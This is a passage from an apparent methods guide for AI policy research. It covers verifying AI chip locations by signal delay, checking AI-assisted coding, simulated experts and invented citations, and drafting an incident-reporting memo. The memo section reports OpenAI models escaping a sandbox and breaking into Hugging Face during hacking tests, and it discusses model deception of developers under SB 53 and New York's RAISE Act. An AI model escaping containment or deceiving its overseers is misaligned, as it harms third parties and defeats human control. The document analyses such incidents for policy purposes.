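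*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) collects questions of this kind about data, computing power, models and their deployment, such as whether a regulator can verify where a chip is or what it has computed, and whether an outsider can check which data a developer used to train a model. The paper is useful for checking proposals that assume one of these abilities. It is starting to become outdated, because it treats chip location as an open problem and Nvidia now has a product for it.

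### From a policy aim to a requirement

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The researcher first turns the aim into a testable requirement, such as "once a month, confirm that each exported chip is outside China". This requirement is already narrower than the aim, because a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting computing time on it.

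The next step is to specify the adversary and the tolerated error. A check that catches a small reseller may fail against an intelligence service. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) expect export paperwork to work only against adversaries of low to moderate sophistication. Specifying the tolerated error requires two figures: the share of smuggled chips the check may miss and the share of legal chips it may wrongly flag.

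The researcher then looks for components that already exist. Apple's iPhones use hardware features to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to verify remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, according to a 2024 primer by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. To verify a chip's location, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning, signal delay and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a set area. Signal delay is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.

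After choosing a design, the researcher analyses it or builds a prototype, then asks people who didn't design it to try to defeat it. The researcher should give the manufacturer the details of any successful attack, but describe the weakness only in general terms in the public report. The cost estimate should cover the staff who follow up alarms as well as the equipment. The study should also state its weakest assumption, so readers know what to check first.

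### A ladder of support

"Feasible" can describe anything from a sketch to a working system. A ladder makes clear how much support a claim has:

| Level of support | What exists | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Argument on paper | A design consistent with physics and known engineering | Whether anyone can build it |
| Existing components | Parts that work in other products | Whether they work together |
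| Prototype | A version that its designers have made work | Whether it works on ordinary equipment and networks |
| Independent hostile test | Results from outsiders who tried to defeat it | Errors and costs in daily use |
| Pilot | Months of use by real customers, with error rates | Whether unwilling users will comply |
| Use at scale | Operation across most of the regulated market | Whether it will withstand new attacks |

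A technology can skip a level. For example, a company may install a tool on thousands of machines before any outsider has tried to cheat it. Those installations are evidence that the tool runs reliably, but not that it is secure.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key that lets them prove their identity. To locate one, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it an unpredictable message. The chip uses its key to answer, and the landmark times the reply. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

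> maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after 20 milliseconds means the chip is at most 0.02 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 2,000 km from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, this doesn't rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is slightly less than 2,000 km away. A reply after 12 milliseconds would, because it means the chip is within 1,200 km.

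The limit also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio and laser links through air or space can carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, which would raise the limit for a 20-millisecond reply to 3,000 km. A cautious study uses this higher speed unless it can rule out such links. At that speed, the limit for the 12-millisecond reply would be 1,800 km, which would still clear the chip.

Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that a device holding the chip's key was within the distance limit at that moment, provided that the key has not left the chip and nobody has tampered with the landmark. It does not show the chip's direction from the landmark, who is using the chip or what they are computing. A slow reply proves much less, because it could be caused by a distant chip, a congested network, an indirect cable route or an owner deliberately adding delay.

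Processing time and server placement determine how useful the limit is. Imagine a chip in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, that takes 3 milliseconds to prepare its answer. With plausible cable routes, three landmarks would give these results:

| Landmark | Cable route | Signal travel time, both ways | Reply time | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60 km | 0.6 ms | 3.6 ms | 360 km |
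| Bangkok | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 23 ms | 2,300 km |
| Tokyo | 6,500 km | 65 ms | 68 ms | 6,800 km |

Only the Singapore landmark shows that the chip is outside China. The limit from Bangkok includes much of southern China, and the one from Tokyo includes the whole country.

Each millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the distance limit. For the Singapore landmark, processing accounts for 300 of the 360 km, so moving the server closer would barely help. The researcher could safely subtract only the shortest processing time the chip might need. If the researcher subtracts 3 milliseconds and the chip can answer in 1, the limit will be 200 km too small, and a smuggled chip near a border might pass.

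*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes combining estimates from several landmarks, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each one. In this example, though, Bangkok and Tokyo don't narrow the location further, because every point within 360 km of Singapore is also within their limits. A few landmarks near places where smuggling is likely are more useful than many distant ones.

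### False alarms and follow-up

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1,000. The check flags 90% of the diverted chips and, because of slow networks, 2% of the legal ones. That is 900 diverted chips and 1,980 legal ones, so only 31% of the flagged chips were diverted. That may be good enough for choosing where to send inspectors, but not for automatically shutting chips down.

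Repeating the check helps if the delays are temporary. If slow replies from legal chips were independent from one check to the next, only about 40 legal chips would fail twice in a row. But chips in a data centre with a permanently indirect cable route would fail every time.

Investigating the 2,880 flags from one round would cost almost $5.8m at $2,000 per case. Chips that never reply would also need investigating, since they may be in a warehouse, broken or hidden. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't detect diversion during shipping and storage, because a chip can't answer until it is installed and connected.

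### What the published studies found

Aarne, Fist and Withers set out the broader idea of "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS and IAPS report on how security features in chips could support rules on AI. CNAS argued that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, and that this breadth hurts American firms. The report mainly argued for developing on-chip governance. It recommended that the White House set up a coordinating group and that the Commerce Department create incentives for chip firms to improve security.

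Later studies gave more specific verdicts on signal delay:

| Study | Verdict | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | Feasible and relatively cheap | Under $1m to set up and maintain for several years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025 | "High" feasibility, relatively low precision | 2–4 years |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | "High" effectiveness, but a novel method | About a year; under $1m for chip software, plus $2.5m–12.5m a year for landmarks |
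| CSET, 2026 | More robust than other remote methods, with significant shortcomings | "Feasible but non-trivial" cost |

The word "feasible" conveys little about how long a method will take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one method a "High" rating but estimates that it will take two to four years.

Cost estimates need similar care. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* breaks the cost of landmarks down into 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Over three years, that comes to $7.5m to $37.5m, far more than the total of under $1m in IAPS's summary of its 2024 study. IAPS's total might be realistic if landmarks can run on existing cloud servers, as they did in a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips. Even the higher estimate is small for the chip industry, but it excludes the cost of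 investigating flagged chips.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the 2024 IAPS study. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published, take their cost figures and much of their account of the method from the 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists the 2024 study as previous work. An error in that study could therefore appear in all of them.

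CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and finds that only signal delay and physical inspections meet all four criteria. In its separate cost analysis, which simulates more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This result holds across many different inputs, but every scenario uses the same model, so an error in the model's structure would affect them all. The true number of smuggled chips is also unknown.

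CSET and IAPS disagree about some alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests "High". In these, an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office. CSET considers mail-in inspections not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald also want chip manufacturers to operate the landmarks, while CSET prefers a certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest.

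Physical inspections have their own problems. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers in place of real ones. Both studies therefore recommend using signal delay to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a team led from RAND, set out ways to verify compliance with international AI agreements and listed the main research problems that remain. Many safeguards would be harder to introduce than location checks. One proposed safeguard, the FlexHEG, is a secure processor built in with the AI chip to enforce rules on its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to a FlexHEG would take less than a year if the processor were already in place.

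### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed a bill on chip tracking and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The evidence differs for each of these three objections.

The method was new for export enforcement. Calling it "untested" was an overstatement, since a rudimentary prototype had worked on H100 chips, but that does not show the method would withstand determined smugglers. CSET shares some of this concern and recommends letting companies try different methods before the government decides whether to mandate one.

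"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest of the three. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's own product is better evidence, because this is only Foster's account of a conversation with no written record, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

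Other objections are about what would happen if the system worked. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) reports concerns that tracking would make buyers uncomfortable and that restricting access to American AI would encourage China to invest in its own. Engineers can't settle these concerns by showing that the method works. A study would need evidence about buyers, such as whether orders fell after a supplier introduced tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that the bill doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. That objection is strongest for chips in transit and those that pass through several resellers.

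### Products and legislation in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify their chips' identity and location. The software, which was previously optional, combines signal delay with data from customers' servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips.

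That puts location checks well beyond a prototype, although their readiness is uneven. Customers who chose to install the software are probably the least likely to be smuggling, so their experience is weak evidence of how well it would work against smugglers. The new requirement will provide a harder test. To judge the results, outsiders would need to know how many legal chips the software flags and how often independent testers can deceive it.

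The Chip Security Act, which the industry association opposed, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The act had not yet become law.

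The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that signal delay is only one of about four options. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. If the department accepted company declarations or scheduled inspections instead of signal delay, a study showing that signal delay works would provide little evidence about whether the law would work.

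### Recurrent faults

The most common exaggeration is to describe something as ready when it is only possible in principle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls location checks "proven technology" and cites prototypes. A prototype is evidence that engineers can build the system, but not that it will catch smugglers at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Opponents make the reverse mistake when they treat an untested system as an impossible one.

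A feasibility study is also flawed if it omits the cost or gives the cost of one component as the total. A full estimate includes servers, maintenance, staff and the burden on legitimate users. Studies that don't specify an adversary also warrant caution, because "the system verifies location" might mean only that it works when the owner cooperates, which is of little use for catching smugglers.

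Engineers also tend to assume that someone else will solve the legal and diplomatic problems. The regulator needs legal authority to demand the checks, and an American inspector usually needs another government's cooperation to enter a data centre abroad. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a registry covering resales between foreign countries might not get that cooperation everywhere. They also discuss accredited auditors at length, though they state that no accreditation system exists.

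Political will may be a feasibility study's weakest assumption. The analyst Winter-Levy told Transformer that location checks make sense as policy only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". A study should therefore state which laws, agreements and government priorities it takes as given, and whether its recommendation would change without them.

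## Using AI models in policy research

AI models already do part of the work in several studies described so far. Epoch AI uses one to code its database, Field and colleagues used Claude to sort interview transcripts, and SaferAI used simulated experts to extend a human panel's estimates. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* used models to extract citations from public comments. Researchers also use them to search for sources, summarise them, draft text and review it. Each task needs its own check:

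| Task | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Missing relevant documents | List some documents the search must find, then see whether it does |
| Summary | Stating a finding more broadly than the source does | Compare each claim with the passage behind it |
| Coding | Missing much of a rare category | Measure the errors in each category on documents coded by hand |
| Drafting | Citing a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Have a person open every citation |
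| Simulated experts | Giving a precise number with little basis | Try the same procedure on quantities with known answers |
| Review | Preferring the weaker paper | Compare the verdicts with those of experts who haven't seen them |

For every task, the researcher should fix the model version and the prompt, record both with the date, and save the output. Companies update and retire their models, so the same prompt may give a different answer a few months later.

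### How analysts use AI, and how well it reads their reports

*Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), an article in *AI & Society*, examines think tanks in the United Kingdom. The researchers invited 554 analysts at 94 think tanks to take a survey and interviewed eight analysts in depth. The survey's sample size is the number of analysts who responded, not the 554 invited.

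AI played a minor role in the surveyed analysts' work. They used it for menial tasks and to help publish and publicise research, but still came up with ideas and developed proposals themselves. Their biggest concern was that inappropriate use would lower the quality of policy analysis, and some worried that think tanks lacked concrete rules for using AI. Analysts who think using AI looks lazy may have under-reported their use, and habits may have changed since the survey.

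*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, had AI systems judge how faithful claims about published reports were to their sources. The systems chose among six verdicts, which separated, for example, unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones, and were right 48% to 54% of the time. Guessing among six equally common verdicts would be right 17% of the time, so the systems had some skill, but not enough for an analyst to rely on them.

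Overall accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but calling a partly inaccurate claim "unsupported" still warns the reader, while calling it accurate does not. RAND tested basic configurations and recommends trying newer reasoning models, so the figures don't measure how well the best current systems perform. The team also tried using AI to write the test claims, but had to correct them heavily.

### Checking searches, summaries and coding

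*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes guidelines for using AI in literature reviews. Researchers first list some studies that the search must find. A model then suggests synonyms and index terms, and people revise the search until it finds enough of the listed studies. This check is necessary because a model trained on 10,346 earlier search queries produced searches with a median sensitivity of 85%, meaning they typically missed 15% of the relevant studies.

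Models have done better at screening, the step in which reviewers discard irrelevant results. In a review of opioid policies, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. A validation test estimated that it wrongly excluded none, with an upper confidence bound of 5%. Other evaluations found poor to moderate performance, so one good result doesn't justify skipping validation on a new subject.

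Summaries need a different check, because a summary can be accurate about the topic and still overstate the finding. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which AI summaries of scientific studies were nearly five times more likely than human ones to overgeneralise. Reviewers should look for missing qualifiers, such as the date, the people studied and the margin of error.

When a model codes documents, its overall accuracy can mislead just as raw agreement between human coders can, because a rare category hardly affects either figure. Suppose a researcher wants a model to find which of 5,000 government documents put a binding duty on AI developers. Two people code a random 200 by hand, report their agreement using Cohen's kappa and settle their differences. They find 20 binding documents. The model is right about 190 of the 200, or 95%, but it finds only 12 of the 20 binding documents and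 wrongly flags 2 others.

The model missed 40% of the binding documents, which are the ones the study is about. Applied to all 5,000 documents, it would report about 350 binding documents when there are about 500. With only 20 binding documents in the test, the 95% interval for the share the model finds runs from about 36% to 81%, so the researcher should hand-code more of them. The researcher should use one set to improve the prompt and a separate set to measure the errors, because the prompt may work well only on the documents used to write it.

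### A worked case: scoring AI policies

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can score policy documents on how strongly they relate to five goals: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Each goal has several weighted criteria, 31 in total. For example, testing requirements make up 25% of the safety score, and whistleblower protections 10%.

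The team's own method splits a document into 200-word passages and converts the passages and criteria into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then scores each criterion by the passage most similar to it. The team developed the method on 91 policies and then applied it to 883 American government documents.

For comparison, the team asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score five of the policies from 0 to 100. The table shows each policy's score on its main goal:

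| Policy | Main goal | Six commercial models | Team's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | Antitrust | 78–100 | 50 |
| US order on exporting American AI | Industrial policy | 30–50 | 53 |
| AI part of the 2026 US defence act | National security | 39–71 | 60 |
| Colorado AI Act | Civil and human rights | 64–88 | 67 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety and security | 50–79 | 55 |

All six models gave each policy its highest score on its main goal, but the size of the scores differed, so a ranking of bills by score could change with the choice of model. Carvão and colleagues compared results across models but did not run the same model repeatedly or reword the prompt, which would have shown how much of the disagreement was random. The prompt also had room for only 35,000 characters of a policy, or roughly 6,000 words, so a model could miss provisions late in a long law.

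Carvão and colleagues argue that commercial models concentrate on a policy's most prominent theme and neglect the rest, while their own method gives more balanced scores. But balanced scores aren't necessarily valid. The method gives the Colorado AI Act, which deals largely with discrimination and consumer protection, a higher antitrust score (54) than the Digital Markets Act (50) or the Sherman Act (41), the founding American antitrust law. All six commercial models gave the Colorado act 0, which seems closer to the truth. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can push scores towards the middle.

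The published tables also contain an apparent error. Two bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act, have the same scores on all six national security criteria as an export rule on model weights. Applying the published criterion weights to those scores gives 43.61, which matches the overall score for the export rule. But the tables list 52.64 and 47.05 for the two bills. Researchers should do simple arithmetic checks like this before publishing hundreds of machine-generated numbers.

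Carvão and colleagues limit how people should use the scores. The scores measure relevance, not whether a policy is good or would work, and the method can't distinguish between passages that promote, restrict or exempt something. A bill that abolished whistleblower protections might therefore score as highly as one that created them. One survey respondent wanted the national security category removed because of "unacceptable error rates in high-stakes domains". The team kept it, but says that the tool does not replace expert legal or political judgement. They recommend commercial models for exploration rather than formal scoring, although their online prototype uses such models to produce its scores.

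### Simulated experts and AI forecasters

A human Delphi study can take months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of an AI model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or an intelligence officer. Another model summarised their answers without attribution between rounds.

Such panels estimate quantities nobody can observe, such as the probability that criminals using AI would succeed in a certain kind of attack. Even a successful attack wouldn't establish that probability, because one success is compatible with many values. Lorenz and Fritz therefore looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass.

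In the first test, panels predicted how well an AI agent had scored on a hacking benchmark, given the scores of other agents. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average score was used as the prediction. In the second test, the panels were given less information, and their accuracy fell sharply when they no longer knew the names of the agents and benchmarks. This shows that the estimates respond to evidence, but most of the improvement came from knowing the agents' names. The panels may therefore do worse on new threats that the underlying model has learned little about.

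Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies with AI models, including SaferAI's small workshop on AI and malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the workshop's Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This is weak evidence that the model's estimates are accurate, since Group B may have been right. In a study of how ice sheets will affect sea levels, the AI panels' median estimate for 2050 under high warming was about half the human experts' median.

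In SaferAI's later ransomware study, both AI panels' estimates of the ransom paid were far lower than the human experts'. The briefing listed a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, giving $165,000, even though the question was about the size of a ransom when a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified this, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. But the problem was found by comparing the estimates with the human answers, and a researcher with only simulated experts might never have noticed it.

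Five simulated experts do not provide five independent opinions, just as repeated runs of a simulated wargame are not independent. In the ransomware study, estimates from different characters played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. When different models played the same character, their estimates still differed by 4.4 points. A researcher should therefore use several models and report their first-round answers. The experts' stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time on the benchmarks.

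AI forecasts can be tested more clearly because the questions eventually have answers. Lorenz and Fritz cite two 2024 studies in which AI models approached the accuracy of human crowds. One study used models that looked up information, and the other combined the forecasts of several models. These results support using AI forecasts on questions whose answers will soon be known, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can estimate the probability of a disaster decades away.

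### AI as a judge of research

An institute might want a model to choose which research proposals to fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

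The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance despite being among the best on general tests of AI agents, so strong general abilities don't guarantee good results on this task.

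The 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The labels also record which proposal experts preferred, not which would have produced better research. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

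These results concern safety experiments, and models might judge policy papers better or worse. Until someone tests that, model reviewers are more useful for finding faults a person can confirm, such as a total that doesn't add up, than for deciding which paper is best.

### Invented citations

In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it, because it cited research that did not exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who had built software to find invented citations, flagged at least four in the draft, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*. Journalists found more. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford's CISAC, reports that at least six of the 67 academic citations were invented. Scroll.in reported that the minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, called unchecked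 AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation" and promised consequences for those who had drafted and checked the document.

Checking a sample would probably not have been enough. If six of 67 citations are false, someone who opens ten at random has a 36% chance of missing all six. Opening all 67 at five minutes each takes less than six hours.

The consultancy KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report on AI agents after GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, found fabrications and mangled citations in it (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). GPTZero benefits from the publicity, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. In November 2026, Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 invented citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

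Replacing false citations doesn't necessarily repair a report. After reporters found at least seven faulty citations in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report in 2025, officials substituted sources that backed its findings and reworded some passages, according to Tuquero (2025). Looking for support after reaching a conclusion makes it easy to overlook contrary evidence. It is better to remove the claim, review the evidence again and tell readers what changed. Some of the faulty citations were to real papers that the report misdescribed, so checking a citation means reading the relevant passage as well as confirming that the paper exists.

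### Disclosure rules

Moghaddam and Alipour want each literature review to have an appendix on its use of AI, written before the work starts. It would name the task, the model and version, the prompts, the test of the model's accuracy, the person responsible for oversight and the conditions for stopping. Researchers would date and justify any later change. Their guidelines set stricter requirements when a model judges which studies qualify than when it suggests search terms, and they rule out AI-written text as evidence.

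Think tanks' rules are usually simpler. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, requires an "AI disclaimer" on every research output if generative AI helped with any part of the research or writing. Researchers who plan to use AI significantly must also tell the ethics committee. RUSI allows researchers to use AI for background reading, outlines and proofreading short passages, but they may not present AI-generated research as their own or enter confidential data into AI tools.

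RUSI's template lists the tasks AI helped with, but not the model, the prompts or the checks. It also says that RUSI accepts no responsibility for how anyone uses or interprets the content. On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* asks for more, including traceable data, reviewed judgements and clear accountability. For the coding example, a useful disclosure might read:

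> We used [model and version] in November 2026 to identify binding duties in 5,000 documents. The prompt and all outputs are in the appendix. In a test on 200 documents that two of us had coded by hand, the model found 12 of 20 binding duties and wrongly flagged 2 other documents. We therefore read every document ourselves before counting. We used no AI to write the report, and one of us opened every cited source.

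## Policy memos and rapid analysis

Most of the methods described so far take weeks or months, but decision-makers often want advice within days. A policy memo is a short document that gives a named decision-maker a decision to make, the options and a recommendation. Unlike a study, which serves anyone interested in its subject and can end by calling for more research, a memo is written to help one reader make one decision by a deadline, so it needs only the facts that could affect the choice.

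Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives must decide by Wednesday 9 December 2026 how quickly AI developers should have to report critical safety incidents under a new federal law. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and California's SB 53 allows 15 days. The member asks for advice that Monday morning.

### A memo on incident reporting

The recommendation comes first, with the decision and its date, because a busy reader may stop there:

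> Support a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Ask the sponsors to cover any loss of control of an AI model, even if no one is injured. If you can win only one of these, choose the wider coverage. The sponsors need your answer by 9 December.

The member asked only about the deadline. The advice on coverage comes from comparing the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with SB 53's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A federal bill, Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), offers a third option:

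| | RAISE Act | SB 53 | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 7 days |
| Start of the clock | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | The developer discovers the incident | The developer knows or reasonably believes that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | Faster than usual, with details left to regulators |
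| Loss of control without injury | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Often covered |

Both state laws set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, so the choice between 72 hours and 15 days matters only for less urgent incidents.

The two state laws define an incident in nearly the same way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn in damage, also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

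These definitions explain the advice on coverage. In August a California official told a hearing that the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have made no difference. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill whose text is on Rep. Trahan's website, would cover weight theft and loss of control even when no one is injured.

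A memo's options should include doing nothing. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state. Most large developers will therefore probably face a 72-hour deadline even without a federal law, so a federal 15-day rule that replaced state rules would give them more time.

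The memo should also separate what its author has established from what the author has inferred or guessed:

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New York's clock can start before the developer is certain | Established | Text of the law |
| A California official considered the break-in outside SB 53 | Established | Public testimony |
| The break-in would also have fallen outside New York's law | Inferred | Nearly identical definitions |
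| New York would not accept a federal 15-day rule in place of its own | Inferred | It can accept only federal rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Reports within 72 hours would help other companies protect themselves | Guessed | No record of such reports yet |

The inference about New York's law is uncertain because of the rule on deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only deception that occurs in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so a lawyer could still argue that the models had deceived the company.

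Developers and the agency would bear most of the costs. Developers would need staff to assess suspected incidents at weekends, and the agency would have to deal with mistaken reports. If the agency received 40 reports a year and spent 20 hours on each, it would need 800 hours, less than half of one employee's year. Both numbers are guesses, and the memo should label them as such. The memo also shouldn't assume that every developer opposes tougher rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, though OpenAI might not accept 72 hours.

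The strongest objection to a short reporting deadline is that the engineers who understand an incident best will spend the first three days containing it, so an early report may be wrong. New York's law reduces this problem by requiring only a few basic facts at first and letting developers amend the report later. A short deadline also doesn't help until the developer knows it is responsible. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing.

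Finally, the memo should state what would change the advice. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January. If it showed that companies often needed a week to work out what happened, the case for Moran's seven-day deadline would be stronger. A report listing no incidents would be little evidence about the deadline, because SB 53 covers so few of them.

### Two days of work

A researcher writing a rapid analysis should read the laws before any commentary on them. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quoted a memo from the governor under which New York's incident-reporting period would begin only when a developer determined that an incident had occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that month that a reasonable belief would be enough. The final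 text includes both triggers, so a researcher who relied on the law firm's early summary would have missed the second.

An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53's reporting deadline as 15 days "of the incident", while the enacted law counts from when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that took three weeks to discover an incident would already have missed the deadline under the committee's description. The bill may have changed after staff wrote the analysis, which is another reason to check the final text.

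The researcher should next check the status of the federal bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. That information is too old for a December memo, so the researcher should call the committee's staff. Bills that haven't become law lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

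The researcher should spend the rest of Monday on other calls. A lawyer who drafts federal bills can explain how courts might read "discover". An official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, may be able to describe what makes one useful. Someone who has handled a cyberattack at a technology company can explain what engineers know after three days. The researcher should also ask a supporter of the 15-day deadline for the best argument for it.

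The memo can leave out the history of AI regulation, the bill's rules on audits, and an explanation of how AI models work. It should mention whether the federal law would replace state laws, because that determines what the member would give up.

The researcher writes the draft on Tuesday morning. One colleague then checks each legal claim against the statute, and someone who prefers the 15-day option checks how the draft describes it. The member's legal adviser should also read the draft. Sending it by late afternoon leaves time for questions before Wednesday.

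### Calibrated wording

In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had agreed to the same words but had in mind probabilities ranging from about 20% to 80%.

Calibrated wording gives such terms fixed meanings. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets this scale:

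| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

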